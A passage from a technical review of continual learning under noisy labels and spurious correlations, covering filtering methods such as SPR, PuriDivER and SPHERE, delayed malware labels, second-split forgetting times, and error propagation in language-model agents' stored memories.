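| HAT | 74.8 (15.0) | 51.0 (0.0) | 51.3 (0.0) | 54.6 (1.3) |

EWC loses accuracy steadily as noise rises, while DER++ barely changes at 10% noise but falls sharply at higher rates. HAT loses more than 20 points of accuracy at the lowest noise rate, yet its forgetting score falls almost to zero. *ErrorEraser* calls such low forgetting scores artificial, since HAT had less accuracy to lose. Millunzi and colleagues' unprotected network shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where forgetting fell from 82 to 58 points as noise rose from 20% to 60%.

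The exact values need some caution because *ErrorEraser* reports that EWC's average accuracy on clean data was 71.2% just after each task and 74.9% at the end, which is hard to reconcile with 14.5 points of forgetting. The effect also varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, 50% noise left EWC's final accuracy almost unchanged, at 32.8% compared with 33.0% on clean data.

Wrong labels can also affect earlier tasks. In another run, only the second task was noisy, with half its labels wrong, and EWC lost 10.8 points on the first task. *ErrorEraser* attributes this loss to the noise, but EWC also forgets on clean data, so the figure alone does not show how much the noise contributed.

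### How biases move between tasks

Researchers can trace a spurious correlation more directly than a wrong label, because they can change the misleading feature in a test image and see whether the prediction changes. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, did this by turning some CIFAR-100 photographs grey. In a strongly biased task, half the classes were 99% grey and the other half 99% colour. In an unbiased task, every class was half grey and half colour. They then took test photographs that the network had classified correctly and switched each between grey and colour. The flip rate, which is how often the answer became wrong, measures how much the network relies on colour rather than the object.

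Lee and colleagues' simplest experiment had two tasks, the second of them unbiased. In a network with no protection against forgetting, the flip rate on the second task was 10.7% after an unbiased first task and 11.5% after a strongly biased one, so only a little bias carried over. The difference was larger with EWC, distillation, replay and PackNet, which reserves weights for each task. It mostly grew as the researchers tuned each method towards stability (retaining old knowledge).

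They then reversed the order, with an unbiased first task and a strongly biased second one, and measured the flip rate on the first task. Now the unprotected network was affected most, and the effect grew as they tuned each method towards plasticity (readiness to learn new tasks). PackNet avoided this backward transfer because it never changes the weights it reserved for the first task. The results match the one-weight example, in which a strong penalty preserves early errors but also protects early knowledge from later errors.

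Lee and colleagues also found evidence that the bias passes between tasks through learned features. They compared the network's internal representations of grey and colour photographs from the unbiased second task. With EWC, the two sets of representations became less alike as the first task's bias and EWC's penalty grew stronger. Accuracy on the second task was similar whether or not the first had been biased, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the difference. This evidence is more systematic than a few attention maps, but it concerns colour bias rather than wrong labels.

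When only the first of ten tasks was biased, the bias still raised the flip rate on the tenth in most cases. Biases also accumulated. With distillation, the flip rate on an unbiased fifth task rose with the number of biased tasks among the first four. In another test, the network judged from photographs of faces whether people were young or old. The first task linked age to gender and the second linked it to smiling, and both biases usually appeared in the third.

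Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, an earlier version of the study, found that on the face photographs a biased first task had no visible effect on the second if the network trained without any protection against forgetting. They suggest that networks forget some types of bias more readily than others.

Ordinary forgetting also doesn't always fix the problem. In a test by Lee and colleagues with ten tasks, each with a random degree of colour bias, the unprotected network had an average flip rate of 53% and an accuracy of 20%. With distillation, the flip rate was 28% and accuracy was 68%. The network that forgot most was also the most sensitive to colour, though this may be partly because a network that barely recognises a photograph changes its answer easily.

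Systematic labelling errors probably behave much like these biases. If labellers label otters in water as beavers, the network can learn that water indicates a beaver and apply that rule in later tasks. Random label flips contain no such rule, so their effects are more likely to spread through poorly learned features or the replay buffer.

Whether later tasks can correct a misleading rule depends on what they contain. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConCon, a dataset for studying this. A single true rule can solve all three of its tasks, but each task also has a misleading feature that predicts the answer. In one version, each misleading feature appears only in its own task, so later tasks contain no evidence against it. In the other, it also appears in the other tasks but does not predict the answer there. In this second version, a network that learned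 to rely on the first task's misleading feature would meet counterexamples in the second task, and a method that strongly protected the first task's solution could slow the correction.

### Wrong memories in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can carry errors from task to task even if its weights don't change. Many agents save records of past tasks, retrieve those that resemble the current one, and use them as examples. This external memory is similar to the buffer, but a stored error affects the next answer directly instead of through training.

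*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents: one that writes code to answer questions about health records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on a computer network. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. If the old output was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error, and its new answer could then enter memory as another bad example.

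They compared three kinds of memory: a small, fixed set of reliable examples, one that also kept every new record, and one that kept only new records that passed a check. A strict check, standing in for a human reviewer, compared each output with the known correct answer. A looser check used a language model's judgement. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
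|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Keeps everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Keeps what a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Keeps what passes the strict check | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

In two of the three cases, the agent did worse when it kept everything than when it learned nothing new, and in the third it did almost the same. To test whether errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved records but replaced the agent's own paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and when the agent kept everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time. Because only the paths differed, this is unusually direct evidence that stored errors cause later ones.

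Xiong and colleagues also deleted records that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the strict check, this raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With the language model as judge, deletion lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deletion sometimes removed useful examples, so it helped only when the agent could reliably tell good records from bad ones.

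Errors can also survive in agents that turn past records into general rules. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken rule can shape an agent's actions, and how the agent then draws the same rule from the record of those actions. Deleting the original rule does not change the records it influenced, so the error can return. Similarly, relabelling an early photograph would not correct the outputs that a network trained on it has already passed to its successor.

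An agent that wrote guidance for each task from its stored records and then discarded the guidance succeeded more often than a version that saved the guidance for later use. This was true on simulated household tasks and online shopping, with both language models tested. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding the guidance raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% on household tasks and from 34.0% to 46.3% on shopping. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gains were smaller, from 92.7% to 96.0% on household tasks and from 47.3% to 54.0% on shopping.

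These results show that saving conclusions can hurt, but not that errors in those conclusions account for the whole difference. A correct rule can also mislead an agent that retrieves it for the wrong task. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later rules that were consistent with errors being reproduced, but state that these do not establish cause and effect. Even when the rules were discarded, earlier guidance could still affect later tasks, because the agent kept records of actions which that guidance had shaped.

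## The view that errors should be filtered out and everything else kept

On one view, wrong labels are a problem of data quality, separate from forgetting. The methods that prevent forgetting are sound and only need better data. A filter should therefore check each example before it enters the memory buffer, so that errors don't have to be removed later.

There are good arguments for this view. A buffer holds only a small part of the data, so a filter can reject many correct examples by mistake and still fill it. If 40% of the labels in a group of 5,000 photographs are wrong, for example, there are still 3,000 correct examples for 1,000 slots. Keeping an error out of the buffer also prevents the hundreds of harmful updates that replaying it would cause. Finally, filtering leaves the rest of the training method unchanged, whereas removing an error from the weights later could damage other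 knowledge.

*Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for filtering when many labels are wrong. Its filtering method learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, with a buffer of only 500 images. With 60% of labels flipped at random, the method reached 40.0% accuracy, while a network trained on all the noisy data at once, which had no earlier tasks to forget, reached 30.0%. At 20% noise, the network trained on everything at once did better, at 65.6% against 43.9%.

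### How the loss reveals wrong labels

Many filters rely on the memorisation effect, which is that networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first and memorise wrong labels later.

At the start of training, a network choosing among ten classes gives each a probability of about 10%, so the loss on every photograph is about $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$. The first updates follow the average gradient over many photographs. Correctly labelled otters look alike, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The photographs wrongly labelled "otter" show many different things, so their gradients partly cancel. The loss therefore falls first on the correctly labelled photographs. Once the network fits those, their gradients are close to zero and most of the remaining gradient comes from the wrong labels, which the network memorises with further training.

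The small-loss criterion uses the period in between. It sorts examples by loss after brief training and keeps those with the lowest. Suppose ten photographs are labeled "otter", three of them wrongly. The loss on each photograph is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to "otter".

| Photograph | Probability of "otter" | Loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clear otters | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.11 to 0.51 | Keep |
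| A beaver | 0.45 | 0.80 | Keep |
| An otter in long grass | 0.30 | 1.20 | Keep |
| An otter half under water | 0.15 | 1.90 | Reject |
| An oak | 0.05 | 3.00 | Reject |
| A bus | 0.02 | 3.91 | Reject |

With a noise rate of 30%, the rule keeps seven of the ten photographs. Six of those seven labels are correct, so buffer purity rises from 70% to 86%. But the rule keeps the beaver, which looks like an otter, and rejects a real otter in an unusual setting. A stricter rule that kept only five photographs would raise purity to 100% but reduce diversity, because the network would then rehearse only clear, typical otters.

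The criterion needs a rough estimate of the noise rate and a network that has trained long enough to find the general pattern but not long enough to memorise the errors. It also needs plenty of data, which a continual learner rarely has at any one time. Kim and colleagues tested two existing filters on 500 photographs at a time. One tracks how strongly a network favours the given label during training. At 40% random noise, the filters removed only 24% and 18.5% of the wrong labels.

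### The early filters

Kim and colleagues' own method, Self-Purified Replay (SPR), was by their account the first to tackle noisy labels and forgetting together. It judges labels without using the loss on them:

1. Incoming photographs wait in a delay buffer. When it is full, a network trains on them without their labels. It learns to represent two altered copies of the same photograph similarly, and different photographs differently. Wrong labels can't mislead it because it doesn't use labels.
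2. The filter takes all the photographs that share a label and links those with similar representations. A photograph scores highly if it has strong links to others that also score highly.
3. A statistical model turns the scores into probabilities that the labels are correct, and the most trustworthy photographs enter a purified buffer.
4. A second network trains on both buffers, again without labels. To classify new photographs, SPR copies this network, adds an output layer and trains the copy on the purified buffer.

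SPR relies on the correctly labelled photographs forming the largest cluster in each class. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, it removed 70.5% of the wrong labels at a 40% noise rate and 54.3% at a 60% rate. These figures imply that about 12% and 27% of the labels in the purified buffer were still wrong.

The method also takes a lot of computation. The two networks train for 4,000 and 3,000 epochs each time the delay buffer fills. The buffer holds 500 images, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs fill it 100 times.

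Kim and colleagues also ran SPR without its filter, storing examples at random but still training without labels. Comparing the two versions shows what the filter contributes. WebVision consists of web images with naturally occurring label errors. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | WebVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 47.4 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 48.0 |
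| With the filter | 44.3 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

The filter raised the score by nearly 18 points at 60% random noise but lowered it by three points on clean labels, where it could only discard correct examples. Kim and colleagues suspect that the examples it kept covered each class's range of features less well. On WebVision, the filter lowered the score by eight points. They suggest that abstract classes such as "Spiral" and "Cinema" have no single cluster of typical images for the filter to find. WebVision is the only one of their datasets with real label errors, so the large gains on randomly flipped labels may not carry over to practice.

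Two methods from 2022 were designed to waste less data. *CNLL*, by Karim, Khalid and colleagues, was meant to separate probably correct examples from suspicious ones more simply and efficiently. It then trains the network on the suspicious ones without relying on their labels, so a photograph of an otter half under water can still improve the network's features. This assumes that the network's guesses about such photographs are good enough to learn from.

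Bang, Koh and colleagues addressed the trade-off between purity and diversity in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*. Their method, PuriDivER, considers both how suspicious an example's label is and how similar the example is to those already stored under the same label. An unusual photograph of an otter can therefore enter the buffer even if its loss is fairly high. But a mislabelled photograph also looks unusual among real otters, so putting more weight on diversity admits more errors.

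### Using neighbouring examples to decide what to replay

Some errors get past any filter, so it also matters which stored examples the network replays most. One common rule favours the examples that the next update would harm. It makes a trial update and measures how the loss on each stored example would change:

$$\delta_i = \ell_i(w-\eta g)-\ell_i(w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on stored example $i$, $w$ the current weights, $g$ the gradient on the new data and $\eta$ the step size.

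Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Replay Through Spatial Coherence in Online Continual Learning*, point out that this rule can backfire when labels are wrong. Suppose the buffer contains a photograph of an otter labelled "beaver", and an update makes the network more confident that the photograph shows an otter. The loss on the wrong label rises, so the rule replays the photograph more often and pushes the network back towards the error.

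Their method, SPHERE, replaces each $\delta_i$ with a weighted average over stored examples that have similar internal representations, whatever their labels. Suppose the loss on the mislabelled otter would rise by 3.0, while the losses on four similar, correctly labelled otters would each fall by 0.4. With equal weights, the average is $(3.0-4\times0.4)/5=0.28$. Suppose also that the losses on five similar oaks would each rise by 0.8, giving an average of 0.8. The ordinary rule would give priority to the mislabelled otter, but SPHERE favours the oaks because a rise in loss across several similar examples suggests that the network is forgetting something.

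SPHERE then shifts replay towards regions with high averages, with a penalty for shifting it between dissimilar examples. It mixes the result equally with uniform replay, so every stored example keeps at least about half its uniform share. Errors stay in the buffer, and SPHERE only limits how often the network replays them.

Sun and colleagues tested it by adding it to several replay methods, including PuriDivER. They used random noise at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST (handwritten digits) and TinyImageNet (200 classes of small photographs). The table shows some of the results as final accuracy in per cent.

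| Dataset and method | Clean | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, plain replay | 19.6 | 14.3 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-100, plain replay with SPHERE | 20.9 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PuriDivER | – | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-100, PuriDivER with SPHERE | – | 39.2 | 39.1 | 36.2 |
| TinyImageNet, plain replay | 16.3 | 12.0 | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| TinyImageNet, plain replay with SPHERE | 15.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 6.1 |

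At 40% and 60% noise, SPHERE raised average accuracy in every comparison on all four datasets. At 20% noise it usually helped, but a few methods did slightly worse with it. On clean labels, leaving PuriDivER aside, accuracy rose in seven comparisons and fell in four, and all these differences were within the spread between repeated runs. SPHERE therefore seems to do little harm to accuracy when labels are clean, though it adds computation that grows with the number of stored examples it scores. At 80% noise, tested only on MNIST, it made almost no difference.

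PuriDivER made a much larger difference than SPHERE. Its much longer training on the buffer doesn't alone explain its lead, because GDumb, which also trains at length but on an unfiltered buffer, reached only 12.5% on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise.

Sun and colleagues also tried SPHERE on a language model that learned four kinds of programming problem in turn. The model received a reward whenever its program passed one visible test, so some faulty programs earned rewards. On the full set of tests, SPHERE reached 49.1% and uniform replay 42.8%. However, a version that scrambled which stored problems counted as neighbours reached 48.6%, so similarity between problems explains little of the gain.

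### Waiting until labels improve

In some fields, labels become more accurate with time. Antivirus engines may disagree about whether a new program is malicious, and their verdicts can take weeks or months to settle. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) train a malware detector on each month's programs in turn. They therefore wait 1, 3 or 11 months before adding new samples to the memory buffer, and then retrain the detector with them.

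To test the effect of the delay, they flipped between 10% and 80% of the labels, then compared a detector trained on the flipped labels with detectors retrained on correct labels after each delay. The table gives scores for detecting malware from later months, where 1 is perfect. The detectors in the table had labels for 20% of the samples in the early months. APIGraph and AndroZoo contain Android apps, and BODMAS contains Windows programs.

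| Dataset and noise rate | No delay | 1 month | 3 months | 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 10% | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.907 | 0.902 |
| APIGraph, 40% | 0.455 | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
| APIGraph, 80% | 0.087 | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.806 |
| AndroZoo, 10% | 0.857 | 0.887 | 0.883 | 0.882 |
| AndroZoo, 40% | 0.590 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.883 |
| AndroZoo, 80% | 0.116 | 0.811 | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| BODMAS, 10% | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
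| BODMAS, 40% | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| BODMAS, 80% | 0.467 | 0.809 | 0.711 | 0.788 |

The gains on the Android datasets are very large at high noise. The 80% rows are extreme because, with only two classes, most labels are then the opposite of the correct one. On BODMAS, the delay brought no clear benefit at 10% or 40% noise.

Waiting also has a drawback, because the buffer lacks the newest malware in the meantime. On APIGraph, an 11-month delay did worse than a one-month delay in 23 of the 24 combinations of noise rate and amount of labelled data, and tied in the other.

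The experiment can't show which delay is best in practice, because its delayed labels are perfect whether they arrive after one month or eleven. Waiting longer therefore had a drawback but couldn't improve the labels. With real labels, the best delay would depend on whether labels improve faster than malware changes. The gains also combine the effects of keeping errors out of the buffer and retraining on correct labels. On AndroZoo, the one-month version scored 0.887 with 10% noise, while SEED scored 0.855 in its main test with no added noise, so the retraining probably helps by itself.

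### What filters miss

Filters can mistake rare or difficult photographs with correct labels for mislabelled ones, and SPR's losses on clean labels and on WebVision suggest that this matters in practice. Defenders can reply that filters no longer have to discard such examples, since CNLL still trains on them, PuriDivER makes room for them and SPHERE keeps replaying them. They can add that a filter gains far more than it loses when noise is high. Both points are fair, but the second depends on knowing roughly how noisy the data are, because a filter may do harm when the labels are already good.

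Filters can miss systematic errors. Suppose labellers call every otter in water a beaver. These photographs resemble one another, so the network learns their wrong label quickly and its loss on them is small. They may also form a large cluster of their own, and their neighbours carry the same wrong label. The small-loss criterion, SPR and SPHERE could therefore all treat them as correct. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors can survive their averaging, and their image tests used only randomly flipped labels. When Kim and colleagues swapped 40% of labels between similar classes, SPR removed 60% of the wrong labels, compared with 70.5% when labels were flipped at random. Such filters miss spurious correlations altogether, because the labels are correct.

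The defenders' best answer is that this problem isn't specific to filtering. If every available label has the same mistake, no method can discover it from those labels alone, and erasing an error later also requires finding it first. The remedy is outside evidence, such as a second opinion on a sample of labels or the later verdicts that SEED waits for. This is a good answer, but it means that a filter can't be relied on to clean the data without help.

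Keeping a wrong label out of the buffer doesn't undo what the network has already learned from it. A network using SPHERE still trains on each new batch, including any wrong labels. Those errors can also distort the representations that SPHERE uses to find neighbours, and Sun and colleagues note that their assumption of independent errors may then fail.

SPR avoids most of this problem because its main network never trains on labels and its classifier learns only from the purified buffer. If someone later finds an error in that buffer, they can delete it and train a new classifier in 50 epochs. But SPR ignores the labels of all photographs outside the buffer, which on CIFAR-10 means 99% of them. It also has to be in place from the start, so it can't help the owner of a model that has already trained on wrong labels and is too expensive to retrain.

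## Whether models forget wrong labels sooner than correct ones

Ordinary forgetting might remove errors that a network has already learned, which a filter can't do. This would take no extra effort, but it would work only if the network forgot wrong labels well before correct ones. At a noise rate of 10%, there are nine correct labels for every wrong one, so a network that corrected every error but forgot one correct label in nine would be no more accurate than before.

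### A test with two halves of one dataset

The main evidence that models forget wrong labels sooner comes from Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They randomly split a dataset in half and trained a network on the first half until it reproduced every label. They then trained it on only the second half, checking after each epoch which first-half labels it still reproduced. In the tests with wrong labels, they had randomly changed 10% of the labels in both halves.

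The second-split forgetting time of example $i$ is the epoch from which the network never again gives that example's label:

$$\text{SSFT}_i=\min\{\,t^* : \hat y_i^{\,t}\neq y_i \ \text{ for all } t\ge t^*\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label in the dataset, right or wrong, and $\hat y_i^{\,t}$ is the network's prediction after $t$ epochs on the second half. If the network predicts the label after epochs 1, 2 and 4, but not after epoch 3 or from epoch 5 onwards, the forgetting time is 5. For an otter labelled "beaver", forgetting means that the network stops predicting "beaver", whatever it predicts instead.

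Networks often relearn examples they have forgotten. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) tracked the examples that fine-tuned image classifiers forgot at least once. In any given epoch, the classifiers had a 2% to 5% chance of forgetting such an example and a 47% to 70% chance of recovering one they had already forgotten. Forgetting an example once is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost it permanently.

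### Mislabelled, rare and complex examples

Networks tend to be slow to learn three kinds of example, which Maini and colleagues call mislabelled, rare and complex. Rare examples resemble few others, and complex ones belong to a large group that is hard to learn. Since all three kinds tend to be learned slowly, learning speed alone isn't a reliable way to tell them apart. On artificial data that contained all three, the network forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly, and it never forgot the complex ones.

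They then tested each kind on real images. On CIFAR-10, the network learned many of the wrong labels at the same time as correct ones. During training on the second half, it soon forgot the wrong labels but kept a large share of the correct ones to the end.

To test complex examples, researchers mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with much simpler images of handwritten digits. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as it learned mislabelled examples, but it didn't forget those photographs as quickly.

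The test of rare examples used CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 broad categories. Each category had five subtypes, ranging in size from 500 photographs down to about 32. The network learned the smaller subtypes later, but a subtype's size had little to do with how soon the network forgot it. This is a fairly mild test of rarity, since even the smallest subtype had about 16 photographs in each half.

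The pattern also appeared in text. Maini and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten sentences that it had forgotten by the third epoch of training on the second half of the data, and all ten had the wrong label. In one, the reviewer praised a piece that "works brilliantly", but the label was "negative".

### How well forgetting times separate wrong labels from correct ones

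The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. In this case, it is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example has an earlier forgetting time than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The table compares forgetting time with two measures taken while the network learns the first half, and with a ranking that combines learning and forgetting times.

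| Dataset (10% wrong labels) | Forgetting time | Number of epochs with the given label | Total confidence in the given label | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.926 |

Maini and colleagues write that forgetting time beats the alternatives on every dataset, but their figures don't quite support this. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.938, slightly below the confidence measure. On CIFAR-100 it scored 0.865, below the 0.899 from counting the epochs in which the network gave the label. They used a different network and a tenth of the learning rate for CIFAR-100, so the lower score may not be due to the dataset alone. Ranking examples by learning and forgetting time together did best or tied for best on every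 dataset, which suggests that forgetting time adds information to learning time.

Counting how often a network forgets an example during its original training was a poor way to identify mislabelled examples, with an AUC of 0.58 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 on MNIST. This is surprising, because *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* found that networks forget mislabelled examples most often, and that none of them escaped forgetting. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network may learn wrong labels so late that it has little time left to forget them.

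Forgetting can lower accuracy even when the AUC is 0.94. Suppose that 2,500 of the 25,000 photographs in one half of CIFAR-10 are mislabelled. A network with an AUC of about 0.94 could have forgotten 86% of the wrong labels by the time it had forgotten 14% of the correct ones. That is 2,150 wrong labels and 3,150 correct ones, so the network would be less accurate on these photographs even if it replaced every forgotten wrong label with the correct one.

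However, the correct labels that are forgotten early may matter less than the others. Maini and colleagues removed the most quickly forgotten examples from the training data and trained a new network on the rest. With noisy labels, its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set improved. With clean labels, accuracy fell by less than when they removed examples at random. Removing the examples the network had learned last was much less useful, and removing many of them did more harm than random removal, presumably because they included rare but informative photographs.

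Removal also helped with 50,000 artificial images labelled by another model. It raised accuracy on real photographs by up to 10% when the images came from an older type of image generator, and by less than 2% when they came from a better one. In that test the second half consisted of clean, real photographs, which someone with only noisy data would not have.

### Why a wrong label can fade before a rare correct one

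Maini and colleagues explain the order of forgetting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a positive score means "otter" and a negative one "beaver". The three features are the typical appearance of an otter, white fur, and an accidental detail found in only one photograph. After training on the first half of the data, the weights are (1, 1, −1). The second half contains many typical otters with correct labels, which raise the first weight to 2.5.

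| Photograph | Features | Score after first half | Score during second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical otter | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Typical otter labelled "beaver" | (1, 0, 2) | −1 | 0.5 |
| White otter, correctly labelled | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The network had memorised the wrong label through the accidental detail. The new otters share the photograph's main feature, so they raise its score back above zero, and the network now classifies it as "otter". They share no features with the white otter, so its score does not change.

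The general version uses $d$ features. Each group of examples has its own pattern, made up of $k$ features with average value $\mu$, and every feature of every example also contains random noise. The first half contains one mislabelled example from a common group and one rare example whose group has no other members. The second half contains only correctly labelled examples from common groups. Let $a$ be an example's score multiplied by its given label (+1 or −1), so that $a$ is positive for as long as the classifier gives that label. Leaving out small constants,

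$$a_{\text{mislabelled}}\approx \log T-k\mu^2B+\text{noise},\qquad a_{\text{rare}}\approx\log T+\text{noise}$$

where $T$ is the number of epochs on the first half and $B$ is the total push so far from second-half examples that belong to the mislabelled example's true group. Both examples start with about the same margin, but only the mislabelled one has the term $-k\mu^2B$, which grows as training continues.

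From this, Maini and colleagues prove two theorems. One shows that, with high probability, at some intermediate point in training on the second half, the classifier has forgotten the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. If the pattern takes up a fixed share of the features, the chance that this fails to happen shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows.

The other theorem covers unlimited training, after which the direction of the weights depends only on the second half. The classifier then almost certainly gives the mislabelled example its true label, and it still gets complex examples right, but it also forgets the rare example. In the otter example, new photographs contain small random amounts of the white-fur feature. Over enough training, these outweigh what the classifier learned from the white otter, and its answer becomes no better than chance. Benign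 forgetting is therefore temporary here, and training has to stop at the right time to keep the rare knowledge.

In the theorem, complex examples come from a group with a weak pattern. The classifier remembers them because the second half of the data contains many more examples from the same group, so it continues to learn that pattern. This reliance on new data matters in continual learning.

### When later tasks contain different classes

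The theory requires new data to come from the same groups as the old, which is possible in domain-incremental learning but not in class-incremental learning. In class-incremental learning without replay, the model sees no new otters that would correct its prediction for the mislabelled one. The term $-k\mu^2B$ therefore disappears, and the theory gives no reason to expect the model to forget the wrong label before a rare correct one.

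Maini and colleagues found something similar when they mislabelled examples from rare groups in the artificial data. The network forgot the wrong labels about as slowly as it forgot rare correct ones, and mostly did not switch to the true label during training.

Real networks may still forget wrong labels early in this setting, but for a different reason, which is that they learn them late. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten networks on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50, without replay. They measured how early a network learned each test photograph from the first task by the share of epochs in which it classified the photograph correctly. The networks mostly kept what they learned early and forgot what they learned late. A memory buffer reduced the forgetting but did not change the order, even when it held 40% of the data.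 The correlation between learning speed and retention was 0.995, but they calculated it from group averages, so it overstates how well learning speed predicts whether a network will forget a single photograph.

This seems to contradict the finding that networks don't forget complex examples, probably because the second half of Maini and colleagues' data kept supplying examples of the same groups, while Hacohen and Tuytelaars' second task did not. Hacohen and Tuytelaars used the standard labels, so their experiment doesn't test errors directly. But networks usually learn wrong labels late, so if the same rule holds, they would be among the first forgotten, along with many difficult photographs that have correct labels.

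Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, found the same mixture. They gave each training photograph a memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to predict the photograph's label if it trained on that photograph. Photographs with wrong labels score highly, but so do unusual photographs with correct labels. They then trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, with a buffer of 500 past photographs. Accuracy on the high-scoring photographs started near 100%, fell sharply over the next two tasks, and then declined about as fast as accuracy on the test set. When the network could train on all past data, accuracy on these photographs stayed high.

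The comparison is not entirely fair, because the network had trained on the high-scoring photographs but not on the test set, so its accuracy on those photographs could fall further. Kozal and colleagues also computed the scores from training on all classes at once, and warn that these scores may not identify what a network memorises when it learns in sequence.

Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *EARL*, where they returned to their CIFAR-10 test with 40% random noise. When they paused replay during the second task, the loss rose faster on wrongly labelled buffer examples than on correctly labelled ones. This supports the claim that models forget wrong labels sooner, for random errors in class-incremental learning and at least over short periods. However, a rising loss means only that the network is moving away from the wrong label, and it may not be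 moving towards the right one.

The argument that networks forget wrong labels sooner because they learn them later also has exceptions. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that networks learned wrong labels before correct ones in arithmetic tasks, and early in training on handwritten digits, when each update used the whole dataset. Most image training uses small batches, so this may not affect the results above. But if networks keep what they learn early, the errors would last longest in such cases.

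### Errors and misleading patterns that recur

The correcting force in the linear model comes from new labels that contradict the old error. Suppose the people who label the second half also call a share $q$ of the otters in water "beaver". If every photograph pushes equally hard, the net push on an old otter in water is proportional to

$$(1-q)-q=1-2q$$

When $q$ is 10%, most of the correcting force remains. At 50% none remains, and above 50% the new data strengthen the error. Random errors fade easily because, unlike systematic errors, they rarely recur on similar photographs.

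Millunzi and colleagues repeated the two-halves test on CIFAR-100 with two kinds of label error. When 40% of the labels had random errors, networks forgot the wrong labels after about 16 epochs on the second half. When the labels came from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, 35% were wrong, and networks took about 39 of the 50 epochs to forget them. Millunzi and colleagues conclude that networks forget wrong labels earlier than correct ones with both kinds of error, and report that the loss still separated wrong labels from correct ones at that point. But forgetting CLIP's errors later leaves much less time before training ends. CLIP's mistakes probably follow visual similarities, so labels in the second half may have repeated them.

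When data contain spurious correlations, the same mechanism can remove useful knowledge. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, using one half of the data and then the other. The first photographs it forgot included horses against blue sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. These photographs were correctly labelled, and they were valuable because they contradicted the misleading link between background and class. The second half of the data contained the same link, so training on it strengthened the link and made the network forget the exceptions. Similarly, a network that associates seals with ice would forget seals on beaches first if later training images kept showing seals on ice.

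Forgotten content can also return when later data resemble it. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that language models had memorised. Some disappeared from the models' outputs and then reappeared when later training text overlapped with them. A wrong label that depends on a recurring pattern might return the same way, so one check soon after a new task begins would not be enough.

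### Learning rates that are too small or too large

Forgetting times separate wrong labels from correct ones only within a certain range of learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. With a very small rate, a large network can learn the second half of the data while forgetting little of the first, and Maini and colleagues found that forgetting times then barely differed between wrong and correct labels. With a very large rate, training can become unstable and the network may forget everything. Rates similar to those used on the first half worked well. Within that range, forgetting times were fairly stable between repeated runs, with a correlation of about 0.8, compared with just over 0.5 for learning times.

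A very small learning rate has much the same drawback as a strong EWC penalty, because it protects errors along with correct knowledge.

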